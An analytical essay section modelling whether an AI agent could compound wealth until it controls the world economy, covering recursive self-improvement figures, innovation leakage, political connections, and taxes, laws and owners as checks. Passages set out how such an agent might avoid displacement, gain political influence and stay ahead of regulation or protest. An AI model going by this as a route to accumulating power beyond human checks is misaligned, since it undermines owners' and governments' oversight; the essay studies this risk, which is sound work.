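
### Growth against displacement

A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose an agent owns 0.1% as much as everyone else put together. Worldwide household wealth is above $400 trillion, so the agent would already have several hundred billion dollars. To match everyone else it needs a thousandfold gain relative to them. If its wealth grows faster than theirs by g a year, counted continuously, this takes

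t = ln(1000) / g

or about 6.9/g years. With a displacement rate of m, the chance of keeping the lead that long is e^(−mt), which simplifies to 1000^(−m/g).

The table uses annual displacement rates of 10% and 2.6%. The lower rate is implied by Bessen and colleagues' latest figure for firms in an industry's top four.

| Extra growth per year | Years needed | Chance at 10% displacement | Chance at 2.6% displacement |
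|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 69 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 points | 35 | 3% | 41% |
| 50 points | 14 | 25% | 70% |
| 100 points | 7 | 50% | 84% |

For a given starting wealth, the agent's chance depends only on the ratio of its displacement rate to its extra growth, so halving the displacement rate helps exactly as much as doubling the extra growth. An agent that started with a thousandth as much wealth would need a millionfold gain, which would take twice as long. With 100 percentage points of extra growth and a 10% displacement rate, its chance would be 25%.

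Displacement here means that the agent stops growing faster than everyone else but keeps what it has. An agent that grew 10 percentage points a year faster for ten years and then lost its edge would own about 0.27% as much as everyone else combined, which is a vast fortune but not enough to control the world.

The 0.1% in the top row holds only if every agent faces the same risk. If half of all leading agents instead face a displacement rate of 20% and half face 2%, as in the earlier example of industry leaders, the average changes greatly. With 10 extra points of growth, the fragile agents have almost no chance of lasting 69 years, while the durable ones have a 25% chance. The average chance is about 13%, more than a hundred times higher than at a uniform 10% displacement rate. A few unusually secure agents would account for nearly all the danger, and they can't be identified from an average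 displacement rate.

There could also be many leading agents. If 100 of them each had an independent 0.1% chance of making their lead last, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%. But their chances would not be independent, since the agents would compete for the same customers and one agent's success would hold back the others.

An advantage of 100 points a year means multiplying relative wealth by about 2.7 each year. Young companies sometimes grow this fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that leading AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But outside investors paid for much of that growth and own a share of the returns, so the founders' wealth may not have grown as fast. Tripling sales also gets harder once they are a noticeable part of the world economy. An agent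 starting with several hundred billion dollars would have to keep multiplying its relative wealth by 2.7 a year for seven years.

### Could AI research supply the speed?

The usual explanation for such fast growth is that AI will improve itself. Better models help researchers build better models, and a leader that kept this process to itself might pull away from everyone else.

Anthropic has measured how much of its own research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the company's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that it completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully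 autonomous in any area.

These figures show who does the work, not how fast it goes. People can slow the work down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI systems also grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, computing figures and results from unreleased models. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, mostly as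 an assistant to people.

In August Anthropic had said AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's 1.9 does not contradict this, though it measures how fast models improve, not how fast research moves. METR also warned that its index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

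Even a real doubling does not mean that the process feeds itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, which means that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms grow at the same rate. An algorithm is more efficient if it needs less computing power for the same result. They use Epoch AI's data to estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

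Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point actually speeds up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower still. They also say the figure has been rising, so their result does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

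At 9% the product is about 0.6. In a simplified version of the model, each gain of 1 then produces a further gain of 0.6, which produces another 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Feedback well below the threshold can therefore more than double the pace of progress, and METR's 1.9 is compatible with feedback in that range. If the product reached 1, the total would grow without limit.

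By the same arithmetic, the threshold over those 16 points would be about a 12-fold gain, since e^(16/6.5) is about 12. Diario Popular reports that some Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. But these were the highest answers, and they concerned a later model, for which the threshold is probably higher. Computing power also limits research, so research would speed up less than 12-fold even if the staff worked 12 times as fast.

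A burst of progress can also stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each used half the computing power and AI improved one until it no longer needed any, the system would become only twice as efficient, and the other process would then use all the power. Progress might also speed up only on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming. That would be less help to an agent that has to deal with suppliers and choose shop sites.

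*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but also notes that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that experts at a workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was.

If there were a gain, it would go first to the model's developer. Competitors can rent the same model, so an agent could pull ahead only if the developer owned it or kept the best model off the market.

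### Do innovations leak?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has disputed stories like Bostrom's since 2008, when he debated the subject with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson argues that innovations spread because rivals copy them, staff carry them to new employers, and inventors often earn more by selling them than by hiding them. He also argues that most progress comes from many small improvements across the economy, so a single project would have to outpace everyone else combined. Britain industrialised first, but other countries soon bought or copied the machines, and Britain never produced more than a small part of the world's output.

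Bostrom and Hanson disagree partly about two quantities, the leader's head start and the speed of progress. Suppose a follower stays four months behind the leader, which is roughly how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 26% ahead (2^(1/3) = 1.26). For a four-month lead to mean a thousandfold advantage, capability would have to double about ten times in four months, or once every 12 days. Hanson's argument is strong at any pace of progress seen so far, but it would fail if progress became fast enough, even if followers stayed only four months behind.

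Leaks can even speed up the whole field without helping any developer extend its lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that sharing improvements between organisations can make research self-amplifying across the field when no organisation could achieve this alone. As an illustration, suppose each gain of 1 at any of three developers leads to a further 0.6 in its own research and 0.25 at each of the other two. The total further gain is 1.1, more than the original 1, so the field accelerates. Each developer alone would get only 0.6, so it depends on the others' progress to keep accelerating.

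Developers have good reason to stop the leaks, though. Anthropic said it cut details from METR's report because they could help other developers. Akcigit and Ates found that followers in American industry seem to learn less from leaders than they used to. Rivals can also copy a method without getting the assets the leader has already bought with the money it earned.

### Political connections

Political influence can protect a leader whose products are no longer the best. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) studied this in Italy, where local politicians can keep a job at a private company while in office, so a company can gain a political connection without bribery. The study combined records of all Italian firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 with company accounts, patents and election results.

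They found what they call a leadership paradox, in which market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have political connections but much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived at a higher rate and grew faster in employment and revenue, but not in productivity. Industries with a larger share of connected firms were also less dynamic.

These patterns alone do not prove that the connections helped, because politicians may prefer to work for firms that are already doing well. Akcigit and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, in this case firms whose politicians narrowly won or narrowly lost an election. The result held up in this comparison. Such firms should be alike in other respects, so a later difference in growth probably comes from having a connection to a politician in power.

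In their model, connections help a firm get through bureaucracy and regulation. Suppose permits and paperwork cost every firm in an industry except a connected leader 3 a year. A newcomer whose product would earn 2 more than the leader's would still end up with 1 less than the leader, so it stays out despite having the better product. By the formula above, a leader that used its connections to cut its displacement rate from 10% to 5% would raise its chance of success from 50% to 71% at 100 points of extra growth, and from 0.1% to 3% at 10 points.

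An AI agent might find it harder to gain political influence than an Italian manufacturer does. Large employers owe some of their influence to their employees, and an automated business has few jobs to offer politicians or their voters. It could still gain influence lawfully by paying taxes, awarding contracts and lobbying. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right that governments attend to whoever they depend on, a state that drew much of its revenue from a few automated businesses would attend to those businesses even if they employed few people.

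### Taxes, new laws and owners

Sceptics also expect people to object long before an agent owns half the world. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition had already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had abandoned $85 billion of projects in three years. But people living near a data centre have a large building to object to, and an agent that held shares and supply contracts in 50 industries would give the public much less to protest against.

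Alarm about AI does not automatically lead to national legislation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a slower pace of AI development, and President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

An agent's owner could end its dominance without waiting for a law. Because an agent is not a legal person, somebody else holds its property and can withdraw the money, sell the business or switch the agent off. Owners also die, divorce and go bankrupt, which breaks up fortunes however well they are managed. Reaching the $131 billion in the earlier example requires owners to spend none of the income for a century. A trust or foundation could do that, and several American states now let private trusts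 last indefinitely. An owner who was getting steadily richer would also have little reason to stop the agent, and the lasting power would then belong to the owner as much as to the agent.

Courts can do less. If the agent has broken no law, they have nothing to punish. An American government that takes private property for public use has to pay a fair price for it, so taking a warehouse from the agent would leave it with the warehouse's value in cash.

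Governments can tax wealth without compensating the owner, but the effect depends on how fast the wealth is growing. A yearly tax of 2% on everything the agent owned would cut a growth advantage of 10 points to 8 and lengthen the 69 years to 86. With an advantage of 100 points, the same tax would lengthen the seven years by less than two months. Delay matters even more, because a legislature might need five years to notice the problem, agree on a law and defend it in court. In that time, an agent with 10 extra points of growth would go from 0.1% to 0.16% of everyone else's wealth, so it would still be small when the law took effect. An agent with 100 extra points would by then own about 15% as much as everyone else.
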